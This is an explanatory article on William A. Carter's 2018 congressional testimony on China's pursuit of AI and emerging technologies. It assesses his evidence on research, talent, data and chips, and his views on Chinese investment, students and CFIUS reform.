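# William A. Carter's congressional testimony on China's pursuit of artificial intelligence

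## What did William Carter tell Congress, and in what setting?

On 9 January 2018, William A. Carter testified before a subcommittee of the US House of Representatives about China's progress in new technologies. He argued that China was using them to cancel out American military superiority, and that the United States should respond mainly by making its forces harder to disable and strengthening its own innovation. Carter worked at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, where he was deputy director of the technology policy programme and researched artificial intelligence (AI), surveillance and cyber conflict. He had earlier analysed geopolitics and the economy for an investment group at Goldman Sachs, and had worked at the Council on Foreign Relations and a New York hedge fund.

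### The hearing

The House Armed Services Committee's Subcommittee on Emerging Threats and Capabilities, chaired by Elise Stefanik of New York, called the hearing while preparing its share of the annual defence bill, in particular the Pentagon's science and technology budget. In the committee's official transcript, *China's Pursuit of Emerging and Exponential Technologies* (2019), Stefanik explains that the members had already studied Chinese cyber operations, hypersonic missiles and directed-energy weapons such as lasers. They now wanted a broader look at what China was investing in.

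Three think-tank researchers testified. Dean Cheng of the Heritage Foundation described a contest in which China was mobilising its whole society, not just its government. Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security ranked China second to the United States in AI, and warned that advances by Chinese companies reached the Chinese military more easily than Silicon Valley's reached the Pentagon. Carter spoke last. His disclosure form lists CSIS as the organisation he represented, while Cheng appeared as an individual.

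Much of the discussion drew on the New Generation AI Development Plan, which the State Council, China's cabinet, had issued on 20 July 2017, less than six months before the hearing. DigiChina's *China’s Plan to ‘Lead’ in AI* (2017), an analysis by the plan's English translators, calls it an ambitious roadmap with targets through 2030. People at the hearing paraphrased the 2030 goal differently. Stefanik spoke of "dominance" and Scharre of global leadership, while Cheng's written statement described it as becoming "a major center" for AI research and applications. Carter grouped the plan with Made in China 2025 and the five-year plan for science and technology as parts of a single effort to develop technology at home. He also thought that this kind of central planning wasted a good deal of money.

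The witnesses also repeatedly discussed military-civil fusion, China's policy of linking civilian companies and research with its armed forces. Chinese leaders had pursued versions of the idea since 1949. According to an article in War on the Rocks, Xi Jinping raised it to a national strategy, then set up a central commission in January 2017 to carry it out, with himself in charge. Carter described the policy in modest terms, as a set of opportunities for government and military researchers to develop products with leading technology companies. He said China had modelled it on American programmes, notably Defense Innovation Unit Experimental (DIUx), the Pentagon office set up to buy from commercial technology firms quickly.

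Carter and Scharre both treated fusion as an advantage China already had. Later contract data give a more mixed picture. *Pulling Back the Curtain on China’s Military-Civil Fusion*, a report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, examined 2,857 notices of AI-related defence contracts from 2023 and 2024. China's established defence companies and institutes still led this market six years after the hearing, although newer vendors and research institutions appeared to play an important part.

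### An American strategy in Chinese hands

Carter based his argument on the offset strategy, the use of new technology to cancel out an opponent's advantage in conventional forces. In his written statement for the hearing, *Chinese Advances in Emerging Technologies and their Implications for U.S. National Security*, Carter (2018) counted two American successes. In the 1950s the United States strengthened its nuclear deterrent to make up for the Soviet Union's stronger conventional forces. In the 1970s it turned to precision munitions, stealth, and a new generation of reconnaissance and communications satellites. The Pentagon announced a "third offset" in 2014, this time relying on AI and robotics, miniaturisation, ubiquitous connectivity and quantum computing.

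Carter doubted that the third offset could work as the earlier ones had. Those succeeded, he argued, because the adversary did not know it was in a race. It kept spending on the forces in which it was already strong while the United States made that strength matter less. In 2018, China knew about the race, had published plans for winning it, and was investing in the same technologies as the Pentagon. It was also weaker in conventional forces, which is the position from which an offset makes sense. Carter therefore called China's effort its own "first offset". The United States had become the "conventional hegemon", the power that others try to offset.

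Carter listed China's offensive cyber capabilities, anti-satellite weapons, electronic warfare (jamming and deceiving an enemy's radar and radio), hypersonic weapons, AI and quantum technologies, and sorted them into two groups by purpose. The first is meant to disrupt American forces by attacking the networks and satellites they depend on. The second, mainly AI and quantum technology, will in his view determine the long-term balance of economic and military power. He judged the United States and China "neck-and-neck" in AI and thought China might already be ahead in quantum technology.

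Carter's grouping matters because each group needs a different response on a different timetable. He wanted networks and satellites made more resilient to attack soon. For the contest over AI and quantum technology, he recommended slower measures, including public money for basic research, faster military purchasing from commercial firms, and an economy that stayed open to Chinese students and investors. The groups overlap. Carter treated quantum technology as a long-term issue, for example, but he also mentioned a Chinese claim to have tested a quantum radar that can detect stealth aircraft, which would directly threaten American forces if it worked. The grouping is still useful because a phrase like "technology race" combines the two problems, even though a bigger research budget would not protect a satellite next year.

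### Why "good enough" was enough

The short-term argument starts from a weakness in American forces. The United States might have more and better aircraft carriers, tanks and missiles than China's armed forces, the People's Liberation Army (PLA), but many of them work badly or not at all without data and connectivity. Carter attributed the slogan "No satellites, no fight" to Chinese military thinkers.

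Carter wrote that what counts is whether Chinese technology is "good enough to render our capabilities ineffective", which is often a better test than whether it is as good as American technology. A jammer, for example, can drown out a satellite's signal even if it is far cruder than the satellite. China could therefore threaten American forces even if it trailed the United States in most fields.

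Carter's evidence that China had such means varied in strength. His statement listed ground-launched missiles that destroy satellites by hitting them, directed-energy weapons, jamming and "spoofing" (sending false signals), and satellites designed to disable other satellites. The missile test is well documented, and Carter cited an April 2007 Congressional Research Service report for it. Cheng told the subcommittee that China might now prefer lasers or particle beams because the 2007 strike scattered debris in orbit and hurt China politically, whereas a strong enough beam can ruin a satellite's electronics and leave the satellite in one piece. For the claim that the PLA had tested jamming of radar and communications and spoofing of GPS, however, Carter relied on an *Asia Times* article headlined "Ship collisions raise specter of Chinese electronic warfare", which is weak support for a statement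 of fact because its headline raises only a suspicion.

Carter's deeper worry was a first strike. Under a doctrine that PLA strategists call "active defense", he reasoned, Chinese officers probe American networks in peacetime for weaknesses they could exploit in a war. They regard this probing as unlikely to provoke retaliation, so it can go on indefinitely, and each weakness they find improves China's position a little. But once an attacker exploits a weakness, the defenders fix it and raise their guard. Cyber weapons are therefore most useful at the very start of a conflict, to the side that moves first. Carter concluded that if the PLA ever became confident that it could cripple American forces for long enough to gain a conventional or nuclear advantage, the American strategic position would be "irreparably compromised".

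Carter's account of Chinese thinking is the weak point in his argument. He cited no source for his claims that the PLA considers probing safe and sees cyber attack as most effective in a first strike. Both are plausible, and the way software vulnerabilities work makes cyber attack most effective in a first strike whatever the PLA believes. But the danger he described depends on what Chinese commanders would conclude from a successful penetration, and he gave only his own reading of that.

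If Chinese confidence is the danger, then American policy should aim at that confidence. Strategists call this deterrence by denial: discouraging an attack by making it unlikely to succeed, as opposed to threatening punishment afterwards. Carter did not use the term but asked for just this. The United States should harden its networks and satellites, and it should also *demonstrate* that its forces could fight without them, since a hidden ability to cope would do nothing to discourage an attacker. The specific proposals were these:

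- Retrain the armed forces to operate in "analog mode", without access to data links and digital technology.
- Buy no new system or platform that lacks some basic level of function when satellites are unavailable.
- Secure the supply chain for the chips in weapons, and develop new ways to test them.
- Stop relying on a small number of superb but vulnerable government satellites. Use commercial satellites, partnerships with other countries, and constellations of smaller and cheaper satellites that are easier to replace.
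- Build backups on the ground, so that the loss of space systems does not leave the forces helpless.

Carter did not claim that any of this was original. He said in his statement that "we know what needs to be done" but that nobody had got serious about doing it.

### The exchange with Representative Scott

The House Armed Services Committee transcript shows that Austin Scott, a Georgia Republican, read the "analog mode" passage back to Carter during questions and asked whether the reason was American vulnerability. Carter said yes. Scott then asked whether the Pentagon was instead becoming more dependent on space, and Carter agreed.

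Carter's explanation was more sympathetic to the Pentagon than the question had been. He said officials recognised the vulnerability and wanted to reduce it, but systems that depend on satellites offered them impressive new abilities. The wars the United States was fighting also did not threaten its satellites or networks, so the services saw little reason day to day to change. Carter asked Congress to point them towards "the next era of threats".

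Scott half agreed, but he thought it illogical that the Pentagon wanted to retire the A-10 attack aircraft and the JSTARS surveillance aircraft, both in use in current conflicts, in favour of systems for a war that might come in ten or twenty years, or never. Carter's programme faces the same difficulty, because preparing for the loss of satellites also diverts some money from present wars to a future one. Nobody pursued the point. Scott then asked whether the United States should put more emphasis on defensive space capabilities and on quantum communications. Carter answered "I do" but elaborated only on space, describing large constellations of simple satellites that are cheaper, quicker to build and easier to replace. Scott asked whether three or four others would take the place of one that an enemy killed, and Carter said "Exactly".

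Carter also discussed satellites with Doug Lamborn of Colorado, who worried about subsidised Chinese competition. Carter replied that American space companies could not compete on price using existing technology, so they were innovating to cut costs. He saw more reason for optimism about the commercial space sector than there had been for some time. His answer is relevant to the resilience plan, which needed a supply of cheap satellites in large numbers.

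### "Frenemy"

Carter feared a Chinese first strike but did not call China an enemy, describing it instead as a "frenemy", a rival with which the United States was in long-term strategic competition. In the written statement, Carter answered "no" to the question of whether the two countries were already in a "cyber war". To Carter, war implied an all-or-nothing conflict in which a country does whatever it takes to defeat the other side. The United States was not prepared to do that in response to low-level espionage and network reconnaissance, which Carter pointed out both countries carried out every day.

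Carter ranked China's offensive cyber capabilities as the greatest short-term concern because China was using them daily to improve its position in small steps. The PLA had also organised itself for this kind of contest by creating the Strategic Support Force in 2015, bringing cyber, space and electronic warfare units together. Carter took this as a sign that Chinese planners saw information warfare as one domain, stretching from intelligence and communications to the whole electromagnetic spectrum. Cheng thought the new force might prove a "fundamental, devastating breakthrough", in organisation more than in equipment.

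The word "frenemy" implies a protracted competition rather than a war, so the sensible response is to deny the rival a decisive opening, year after year, while the two countries go on trading and exchanging students. Carter made a similar point in the closing pages, warning that Russia, Iran and North Korea could see the same American weaknesses and that the United States should therefore concentrate on its own strength and agility and "not just on 'beating China'".

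### Other hearings

This hearing is easy to confuse with a later one, *Technology, Trade, and Military-Civil Fusion* (2019), whose subtitle begins "China's Pursuit of Artificial Intelligence". A different body, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, held the later hearing on 7 June 2019. Congress created the commission to monitor the security implications of trade with China. The witnesses on AI were Jeffrey Ding of the University of Oxford, Helen Toner of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, and Elsa Kania of the Center for a New American Security. Carter was not on any of the panels. The one indirect link is that his 2018 statement cites Kania's November 2017 report on China's military use of AI four times, including for its account of military-civil fusion.

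Carter testified before Congress again on 5 November 2019, this time to a Senate Judiciary subcommittee on data security. *Ensuring Data Security Against Lawful and Unlawful Threats in the Digital Age* (Carter, 2019) describes China's theft of personal records and trade secrets, and its use of facial recognition, drones and biometric scanners to monitor and detain minorities in Xinjiang. It does not assess how advanced China's AI was or how it compared with America's. The January 2018 testimony is the only one known in which Carter did so.

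## How strong did Carter judge China's AI to be, and was the evidence good?

Carter called the United States and China "neck-and-neck" in AI, but his evidence showed a Chinese field that was large, improving fast and second to the American one. Scharre drew that conclusion at the same hearing, and Carter came close to it in a longer study twenty months later. Carter's judgment that the United States led in talent was better supported. His arguments about data and chips each relied on a striking number that was a poor measure of strength in AI.

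### Research and products

In his written statement, Carter supported the judgement with a count of research papers and a list of products. He wrote that Chinese researchers published more AI papers than researchers in any other country, but that scientists cited American papers more often, which suggested they had more influence. His source was a *Times Higher Education* article from May 2017. He then credited Chinese companies with "significant breakthroughs" in language processing, real-time translation, image analysis and self-driving cars, and cited one press article for each. Three of the four headlines are about the search firm Baidu. One of these, about a Baidu supercomputer that beat Google at image recognition, dates from May 2015.

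None of this evidence shows that China had caught up with the United States. The citation gap points to an American lead, as Carter partly acknowledged. The article on self-driving cars reported that Baidu had started road tests, which shows that it had entered the field but not how well its cars drove. Carter later compared Baidu with an American competitor in *Smart Money on Chinese Advances in AI* (2019), a CSIS study he wrote with William Crumpler. The study reported that Baidu had driven more than a million miles in total across 13 Chinese cities, while Google's Waymo passed a million miles a month in 2018.

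Carter could have made a better case from one of his own sources. Kania (2017), in *Battlefield Singularity*, noted that Chinese teams had dominated the 2016 and 2017 rounds of ImageNet, an image-recognition contest. Yitu, a Chinese start-up, had just come first in a face-recognition contest run by an American intelligence research agency. A major AI conference had accepted about as many papers from China as from the United States in 2017. These are better measures than a count of publications because they depend on reviewers' judgments or test results. Kania still concluded that China lagged behind the United States in cutting-edge research and development. The House Armed Services Committee transcript shows that Scharre gave the members several of the same facts and still ranked China second.

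Carter was a little more guarded in person than in writing. His written statement warned that China had probably embellished some of its advances in quantum technology, and at the hearing he extended the warning to AI. He also told James Langevin of Rhode Island, the subcommittee's senior Democrat, that the United States had a "huge advantage" in private investment, because American companies were investing large sums and American investors chose better. Carter regarded the private sector as the main source of new strategic technology, so an advantage that large is hard to reconcile with the two countries being tied.

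In January 2018, Carter said China had reached parity in AI, which the Chinese government itself had not claimed. Its New Generation AI Development Plan set a goal of keeping pace with the most advanced countries by 2020, two years after his testimony, followed by leading results by 2025 and the top position by 2030.

Jeffrey Ding gave a fuller assessment in June 2019, when he told the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission that China was not poised to overtake the United States in AI. He was responding to the common view that it was, not to Carter in particular, and he blamed that view on what he called the "AI abstraction problem". People use "AI" for everything from branches of mathematics to swarms of drones, so a claim that a country leads in AI has no clear meaning. Ding proposed comparing countries separately on research, on each layer of the industry from basic software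 to finished products, and on particular fields such as computer vision.

The counts that favoured China then looked much less impressive. China had led the United States in the number of AI papers since 2006, but in 2016 Chinese papers received 15 per cent fewer citations than the world average and American papers 83 per cent more. China's patent office received the most applications for new AI inventions, but applicants later filed only 4 per cent of their Chinese applications in another country, compared with 32 per cent of American ones. Filing abroad costs money, so it is a rough sign that the owner thinks an invention is valuable. Open-source AI software provides shared tools that other developers build on. The main developers of 66 per cent of these projects were in the United States, and those of 13 per cent were in China.

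Ding did find fields in which China was ahead, notably face recognition, with 900 Chinese patents in 2017 against fewer than 150 American ones, though this patent count has the same weakness he had just described. Describing China's AI as a whole as "neck-and-neck" or "behind" hides this variation between fields.

### Talent

Jackie Speier of California described a Chinese laboratory in a former shoe factory, where 3,000 people were working on the genome, and asked whether China had eclipsed the United States. Carter replied that the number of researchers was not all that mattered. In AI, synthetic biology and quantum research, he said, there was a huge difference between the top 50 percent of researchers, the top 10 percent, the top 1 percent and the top 0.01 percent. He believed that the best people in many of these fields were still at American institutions, but he gave no figures.

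Figures that Ding collected in 2019 support Carter's view, and the American lead grows as the definition of talent narrows. The research institute of Tencent, a Chinese internet company, used a broad definition and counted 78,700 AI specialists in the United States and 39,200 in China, about two to one. Element AI, a Canadian company, counted only experts and found 41 per cent of them in the United States and 2 per cent in China, about twenty to one. Researchers at Tsinghua University in Beijing ranked China second worldwide for total AI talent but sixth for top talent.

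China had more trouble keeping AI researchers than training them. Tsinghua University ranked second to Carnegie Mellon in contributions to the main AI conferences, and the education ministry had recently approved 35 elite universities to offer AI degrees. But many of the best graduates left. Carter and Crumpler reported that a quarter of the authors at the 2018 NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, were born in China. Fewer than a third of those authors worked or studied in China, while 60 per cent were at American companies or universities. On these figures, Chinese-born researchers at American institutions made up about 15 per cent of all the conference's authors, and those in China about 8 per cent at most.

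The Chinese government had been trying to reverse this flow since 2008 through the Thousand Talents Program, which recruits researchers from abroad. A Chinese expert who had stayed in America told Carter and Crumpler that the program had little effect on elite researchers because they could win research money abroad without worrying about air quality, food safety, their children's schooling or intellectual freedom. They also wanted to work near the leaders of their field, most of whom were outside China. Carter and Crumpler suspected that the program appealed mainly to middling researchers, who found grants harder to get.

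This supports Carter's answer to Speier, but part of the American lead consisted of Chinese researchers, who could leave. Helen Toner told the commission in 2019 that more than 85 per cent of Chinese doctoral students in computer science and engineering in the United States intended to stay. American policy on Chinese students therefore directly affects how the two countries rank.

### Data

Stefanik opened the 2018 hearing with a forecast that China would have roughly 30 per cent of the world's data by 2030. She called data an "enabling commodity", meaning a resource that helps to build weapons or sensitive technologies. Carter used the same forecast and added that China would have 20 per cent in 2020. He called this "a huge advantage", because AI systems learn from large volumes of data.

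Carter took the figures from Kania, who had taken them from a May 2017 comparison of Chinese and American AI by CCID, a research institute under China's industry ministry. Neither Carter nor Kania explained how CCID had arrived at its projection. Carter also left out Kania's reservations. She thought that synthetic data, which computers generate, might make large collections of real-world data less important. She also noted that the value of data depends on context. The PLA, for instance, might struggle to gather useful data on its own forces and those of its adversaries.

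Carter responded to the forecast by arguing that even if China held 30 per cent of the data, the other 70 per cent would be elsewhere, and American companies had a "tremendous head start" on it. Facebook had more than 2 billion users, compared with China's population of 1.4 billion. Gmail had more users than any Chinese email service, and Facebook's messaging services had more than any Chinese rival. These users also lived all over the world, while Chinese companies' data came almost entirely from Chinese consumers.

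Carter argued that the American advantage depended on companies' freedom to operate abroad and move data across borders, so he wanted Washington to resist data localisation (laws that make companies keep data in the country where they collect it), protectionism, and privacy rules that harmed American technology firms. He counted the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation, which was about to take effect, among the threats and described it as targeting American companies' ability to compete. He accepted that privacy concerns were legitimate and asked for a balance between them and the needs of AI developers. He also proposed trade agreements and partnerships to keep data flowing between friendly countries. He told Langevin that a community of like-minded nations would give the United States the advantage of scale that China had always enjoyed.

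The argument does not show that American companies hold the data China lacks. China's 30 per cent is a share of all the world's data, whereas Facebook's user numbers cover only one company's customers. The other 70 per cent includes the records of European hospitals, Indian banks and Japanese factories.

Toner's testimony raises a deeper problem for both the forecast and Carter's answer to it, because if she was right, a country's share of the world's data is a poor measure of its strength in AI. She argued that people had exaggerated data's importance as a general strategic resource, "the new oil". An AI system learns patterns, so it needs data about the particular problem it has to solve. Purchase histories help predict purchases and driving recordings help improve self-driving cars, but neither is much use for the other task. Toner thought that even if China kept looser privacy rules,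 the main effect might be to help Chinese companies sell more effectively to Chinese consumers. She considered the United States well placed in several areas that matter for security, because it had far more bases and platforms than China, in more environments and with more sensors.

This objection weakens Carter's point about diversity less than his point about volume. Carter and Crumpler found that less than 7 per cent of visitors to Baidu's website came from outside China, while 73 per cent of visitors to Google's came from outside the United States. Google's voice assistant worked in 30 languages, while Chinese assistants worked almost only in Mandarin and other Chinese dialects. Before Baidu released a smart speaker in Japan, it spent seven years training the system on data from a Japanese keyboard app whose developer it had bought.

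Carter and Crumpler also found that China's own restrictions were holding it back. Its limits on moving data across borders discouraged foreign partners and cut Chinese firms off from outside data. Its mapping rules barred public maps more precise than five metres, which slowed work on self-driving cars. These findings support Carter's case against localisation. The evidence for his suspicion of privacy law is weaker. Toner pointed out that China had introduced its own personal information standard in May 2018, modelled heavily on the European regulation but somewhat more permissive, so democracies were not the only countries burdened by privacy rules.

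### Chips and compute

Carter used computer chips to show what Chinese industrial planning could achieve. He described high-end chips as a "critical enabler" of technologies such as AI. In 2014 the central government issued guidelines for the industry and set up a national investment fund, which had since provided over $20 billion. Carter credited these measures with raising the industry's revenue by almost 20 per cent in 2017, against 3.4 per cent in the rest of the world. He added that 2017 was the first year in which China's industry earned more from designing chips than from packaging and testing them, and took this as a sign of growing sophistication.

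Carter's growth figure may be a forecast for the coming year that he reported as a result for the past one. His source was a November 2017 press release from TrendForce, a market research firm, and its headline gives 19.86 per cent as the growth expected for 2018. The choice of measure matters more than the year, because revenue can rise quickly from a low base and an industry can sell many simple chips without being able to make an advanced one. In 2019 Ding took a much less favourable view of the fund, saying that it had spent only a fraction of a $150 billion allocation and had failed to bring about advances at the technological frontier.

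Carter also treated chips purely as an industry, and his statement does not estimate how much compute either country had. Compute is the processing power, mostly from specialised chips, that AI developers need to train and run their systems. The closest evidence at the hearing was Cheng's remark that the world's two fastest supercomputers were Chinese and that the faster one ran entirely on Chinese-made chips. That was an achievement, but one exceptional machine does not show what processors China's AI companies could obtain, or from whom.

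By October 2019 Carter was describing the chip industry quite differently. The US Commerce Department had just put export restrictions on 28 Chinese organisations, including several leading AI companies. In CSIS's *Understanding the Entities Listing in the Context of U.S.-China AI Competition*, Carter and Crumpler expected China to respond by trying to build its own supply chain, but thought it would struggle. China produced only 16 per cent of the chips it used, and Chinese firms made only half of those. Even Chinese experts conceded that the United States was two to three generations ahead, a gap that would take at least ten years to close. China was investing heavily in memory chips and chip factories, but it had made comparatively little effort to replace the more advanced processors it bought from American firms, including the graphics processing units (GPUs) commonly used to train AI.

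In 2018 Carter cited a $20 billion fund and rising sales as evidence that Chinese policy worked. In 2019 he and Crumpler observed that China had spent tens of billions of dollars over decades and still could not make high-end chips. If money and political will were enough, they argued, China would have ended its dependence years earlier. They still expected the investment to pay off eventually, but estimated that this would take at least ten years. That means 2029 or later, so as of December 2026 it is too early to judge their estimate.

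### From "neck-and-neck" to "uneven"

Carter's 2019 study with Crumpler had a much better foundation than the testimony. The research team made four trips to China over 18 months, visited facilities and interviewed engineers, investors, officials and reporters. Carter and Crumpler then measured China's progress towards four goals that they found in the New Generation AI Development Plan. Some of their main findings were these:

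| Goal | Signs of strength | Signs of weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Lead fundamental research | 265 papers accepted at a major 2018 conference, against 268 from the United States | 30 per cent more papers submitted than the Americans to reach that total; only four of the 50 universities best represented at NeurIPS in 2017 |
| Lead applied research and products | 37.1 per cent of the world's AI patent applications, against 24.8 per cent for the United States; the best systems for Mandarin | Only 37 per cent of patents kept up beyond five years, against 85.6 per cent in the United States |
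| Build a world-leading industry | $4.9 billion raised by AI start-ups in 2017, against $4.4 billion in the United States | Private funding for start-ups below a third of the American level in the first half of 2018; little success in foreign markets |
| Use AI in traditional industries | Labour shortages and state incentives that pushed factories to automate | American industries 3.7 times as digitised; American spending on software about 13 times as high |

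In interviews, Chinese face-recognition companies eagerly praised their own technology, but many privately dismissed their Chinese competitors' claims and said the rest of the country's AI industry was still behind America's. Specialists from around the world, including China, agreed that American companies generally remained ahead in face recognition, where Ding had seen a Chinese lead based on patents.

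Carter and Crumpler considered the fourth goal the real test. They expected most of AI's economic value to come from factories, banks, insurers and public services, but China's successes so far had mostly been in consumer services, which they regarded as easier. Many traditional companies had not begun to organise the data AI would need, and more than 40 per cent did not yet treat AI as a strategic priority.

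Carter and Crumpler judged overall that China's progress "remains uneven" and that the United States still led in fundamental research and key technologies. They wrote that parity by 2020 "seems ambitious", and that China could become the leading AI power by 2030 but was not certain to. They still believed that China was "closing the gap quickly", and the evidence supports Carter's view that it was catching up. The evidence is a fair test of what he said in 2018, but it predates the large language models behind today's chatbots, so it is a poor guide to where the two countries stand in December 2026.

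## Why did Carter oppose shutting out Chinese students and investment?

Carter thought China was catching up partly by acquiring American technology, but he opposed keeping Chinese money and students away from that technology, a remedy then gaining support in Washington. In his written statement, he responded to a report that Michael Brown, a former chief executive of the security company Symantec, and Pavneet Singh wrote for DIUx. Officials had been passing the report around the government since early 2017.

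### The DIUx report

*China's Technology Transfer Strategy* (Brown and Singh, 2018), the updated public version, is mainly about venture capital, which is money invested in young companies in return for shares. Chinese investors took part in 10 to 16 per cent of American venture deals from 2015 to 2017. They favoured fields that also interested the Pentagon, such as AI, robotics and self-driving vehicles. Brown and Singh feared that China would learn about these technologies as early as the American military did. They also noted that the Pentagon might lose a supplier by refusing to work with a start-up that had taken Chinese money.

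Besides venture capital, the routes they described included industrial espionage, cyber theft, joint ventures, recruitment of Chinese engineers working abroad, and the systematic collection of published research. American universities were another route, since about a quarter of their graduate students in science and engineering were Chinese.

Brown and Singh thought the government's two main defences had gaps. The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), a group of government agencies that reviews foreign deals for security risks, could act only when a foreign buyer gained control of an American business. Minority stakes and many joint ventures therefore escaped review. Export controls, which require a government licence to supply certain goods or technology abroad, mostly covered finished products. Companies also had to work out for themselves whether the controls applied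 to them, which a small start-up might not do.

The 2017 version recommended that the Pentagon list critical technologies and restrict Chinese investment in them, according to Fortune's *U.S. May Restrict Chinese Investment in Silicon Valley AI* (2017). It also recommended letting Chinese graduate students stay in the United States after their studies, which was close to what Carter wanted. In his statement, Carter mentions only the investment proposal.

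### Carter's objections to restricting investment

Carter first argued that a restriction would be hard to enforce, because disguising the source of money is easier than tracing it. Cheng gave the subcommittee an example: a Chinese buyer could appear as "Orange Venture Capital", headquartered in New York or Delaware. *Comments to the US Treasury Department Regarding the CFIUS Known Investor Program* (2026), from the Washington think tank ITIF, still asked for stronger procedures against buyers with Chinese government influence or funding. But a rule can work without catching everyone, since it stops investors who are unwilling to break the law. Carter's objection also applies to the CFIUS reviews he supported, because a disguised investor can evade those too.

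He then pointed out that China would still have other ways of acquiring technology. Brown and Singh's list of those ways supports this, but closing one route still helps if the others do not supply the same thing. Brown (2018), in *Statement before the Subcommittee on Monetary Policy and Trade*, argued that investors gain know-how and a chance to recruit staff, which are harder to steal than files. They also see many more companies than they fund. Brown thought it likely that Chinese investors together had looked at more than half of recent American venture financings.

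Carter did not ask whether venture investment was transferring technology to China, although this was a weak point in Brown and Singh's DIUx report. MacroPolo's *Does Chinese Venture Capital in Silicon Valley Threaten US Tech Advantage?* (2018) concluded that they had inferred the transfer from China's motives without showing that it happened. The funds with the clearest links to the Chinese state were among the least active in Silicon Valley. Brown and Singh also described Hax, a programme that helps start-ups build hardware, as a Chinese venture firm involved in nearly half of the deals with Chinese investors from 2014 to 2016. European entrepreneurs founded and ran Hax, and a global investment firm funded it. MacroPolo's writer disclosed having worked with the founder of Sinovation, another fund in the DIUx report, but the report's error about Hax is a large factual one.

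Carter's last objection was that a restriction would push China towards espionage and cyber theft, and towards investing more at home. Brown and Singh had described theft on a huge scale before any such restriction existed, so a restriction could have increased the theft but not started it. Jamestown Foundation's *The Shapeshifting Evolution of Chinese Technology Acquisition* describes how smuggling of goods later re-emerged after American technology controls, along with false declarations about who will use a product. That fits Carter's warning, but smuggling is usually slower and more expensive than buying openly, so a control can still do some good when people evade it.

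### Students and money

Carter argued that talent and capital strengthen the country where they end up. If China wanted to send its best students to American universities and billions of dollars to American start-ups, he wrote, "so much the better for us". He thought the government should concentrate on keeping them there. Investment in an American company also kept that money from a Chinese competitor.

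This argument is weaker for money than for people. Brown estimated that Chinese investors supplied only about 5 per cent of the dollars in American venture capital. MacroPolo explained that the DIUx percentages were higher because they counted everyone's money in any funding round that a Chinese investor joined. Brown concluded that American start-ups could do without the Chinese share. MacroPolo agreed about the money but thought the connections that came with it were harder to replace. Chinese investors could introduce a small hardware company to the factories and engineers of Shenzhen, where entrepreneurs said a week's work was worth a month in the United States. According to the House Armed Services Committee transcript, Scharre told the hearing that "dollars are fungible" but that people are the most valuable asset in innovation.

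Brown and Singh wrote that nearly all Chinese graduate students in science and engineering would take their skills home because their visas did not let them remain. If true, this would undermine Carter's case. But it is very hard to reconcile with Helen Toner's 2019 testimony that the great majority of Chinese doctoral students in computer science and engineering intended to stay, even though her figure measures intentions and leaves out master's students.

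More recent work also supports Carter. Simon (2026), in a brief for the Quincy Institute, a think tank that favours military restraint, describes an American "capture effect", in which the United States attracts strong foreign students, keeps many of them through their most productive years, and gains research, patents and companies from their work. Simon accepts that theft of intellectual property, illicit technology transfer and undisclosed conflicts of interest are real problems. These problems justify checking particular people and projects, but they do not outweigh the gains from the many students who stay.

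American policy on admitting Chinese students and researchers has moved back and forth. In 2018 the State Department began limiting some visas for Chinese graduate students in sensitive fields to one year. In May 2020 President Trump barred graduate students and researchers with ties to institutions that support military-civil fusion, a restriction that President Biden kept. Congress considered exempting foreign scientists with advanced degrees from limits on permanent residence, but dropped the exemption from the CHIPS and Science Act in 2022. In May 2025 Secretary of State Marco Rubio said the government would "aggressively revoke" Chinese students' visas. Three months later Trump said 600,000 Chinese students would be welcome.

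The number of Chinese students in the United States fell from about 372,000 in 2019–20 to 266,000 in 2024–25, according to the Institute of International Education. The pandemic and better universities in China probably explain part of the fall, so it can't all be attributed to visa policy.

### What Carter was willing to restrict

Carter called reform of CFIUS "essential" and supported the bill then before Congress. He particularly wanted the committee to oversee joint ventures and non-controlling investments, which may give an investor access to a company but not control of it. He wrote that the government should do more to find and stop deals that truly threatened strategic industries, without trying to end all Chinese investment. For other deals, he wanted the government to act against intellectual property theft and unfair competition, and to press China to open its own market to American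 companies.

At the hearing, he said CFIUS should also consider enabling commodities such as data. His example was Ant Financial, a Chinese payments company that had just abandoned its purchase of the American money-transfer firm MoneyGram because CFIUS would not approve it. James Lewis, Carter's colleague at CSIS, had made the same proposal to a U.S. Senate committee in written answers after a September 2017 hearing. Kevin Wolf, a former Commerce Department official, told the same committee that a foreign government with enough personal records could look for debts, affairs or a child's drug problem and use them to blackmail American officials.

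CFIUS can also approve a deal with conditions, an option Carter does not discuss in his statement. Under one arrangement Wolf described, American citizens would run a separate company that controlled the personal data. The foreign buyer could not see the data but could still profit from the deal and take part in activities that did not involve it. Brown and Singh were sceptical of such agreements because nobody had the staff to check that companies kept to them.

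Carter's support for CFIUS is consistent with his case for openness if the aim is to limit what an investor can learn or influence. Brown took almost the same position, despite Carter's criticism of the DIUx report. He welcomed passive investors from any country, including China, but objected to Chinese firms investing directly in start-ups working on critical technologies. He also told Congress that defensive measures were "not the key to winning" and asked for more federal research money, as Carter had.

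Congress passed the reform in August 2018. CFIUS can now review a non-controlling investment in a company that works with critical technology, critical infrastructure or sensitive personal data if the investment gives a foreign investor a board seat, access to private technical information or a say in important decisions. Largely passive investors in a fund are exempt. Carter therefore got his changes on non-controlling investments and data, but he got less on joint ventures. Congress dropped a provision that would have let CFIUS review American companies' transfers of technology to foreign partners, and left those transfers to export controls, which it revised in a companion law. David Hanke (2021), who worked on the reform as a Senate aide, recalled that business groups supported the final bill partly because it was paired with the export control law.

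Chinese investment in the United States fell from about $46 billion in 2016 to about $5 billion in 2018, according to the Rhodium Group. Most of the drop came before the new powers took effect, and Beijing's own limits on sending money abroad were a major cause.

Washington has since restricted American investment in China as well. A rule that took effect in January 2025 bars Americans from investing in some Chinese AI companies, depending on what their systems are for and how much computing power was used to train them. Congress wrote similar limits into law that December. Coalition for Prosperous America's *House Hearing on China Investment in US Reveals Much More Needs to* (2026) reports that members of a House committee discussed gaps in these "reverse CFIUS" rules the following month. Carter's statement does not deal with American investment in China, but his reasoning gives some support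 to limiting it, because if Chinese investment strengthens America, American investment should also strengthen China.

### The dispute over technology lists

According to the House Armed Services Committee transcript, Rick Larsen of Washington asked the witnesses how Congress could write a CFIUS law broad enough to cover technologies nobody had thought of yet. Scharre suggested requiring the executive branch to keep an updated list of critical technologies. Cheng disagreed, saying export controls had shown that officials had every incentive to add a technology to such a list and none to remove one. He said a long list could kill the "golden goose" of a good investment climate.

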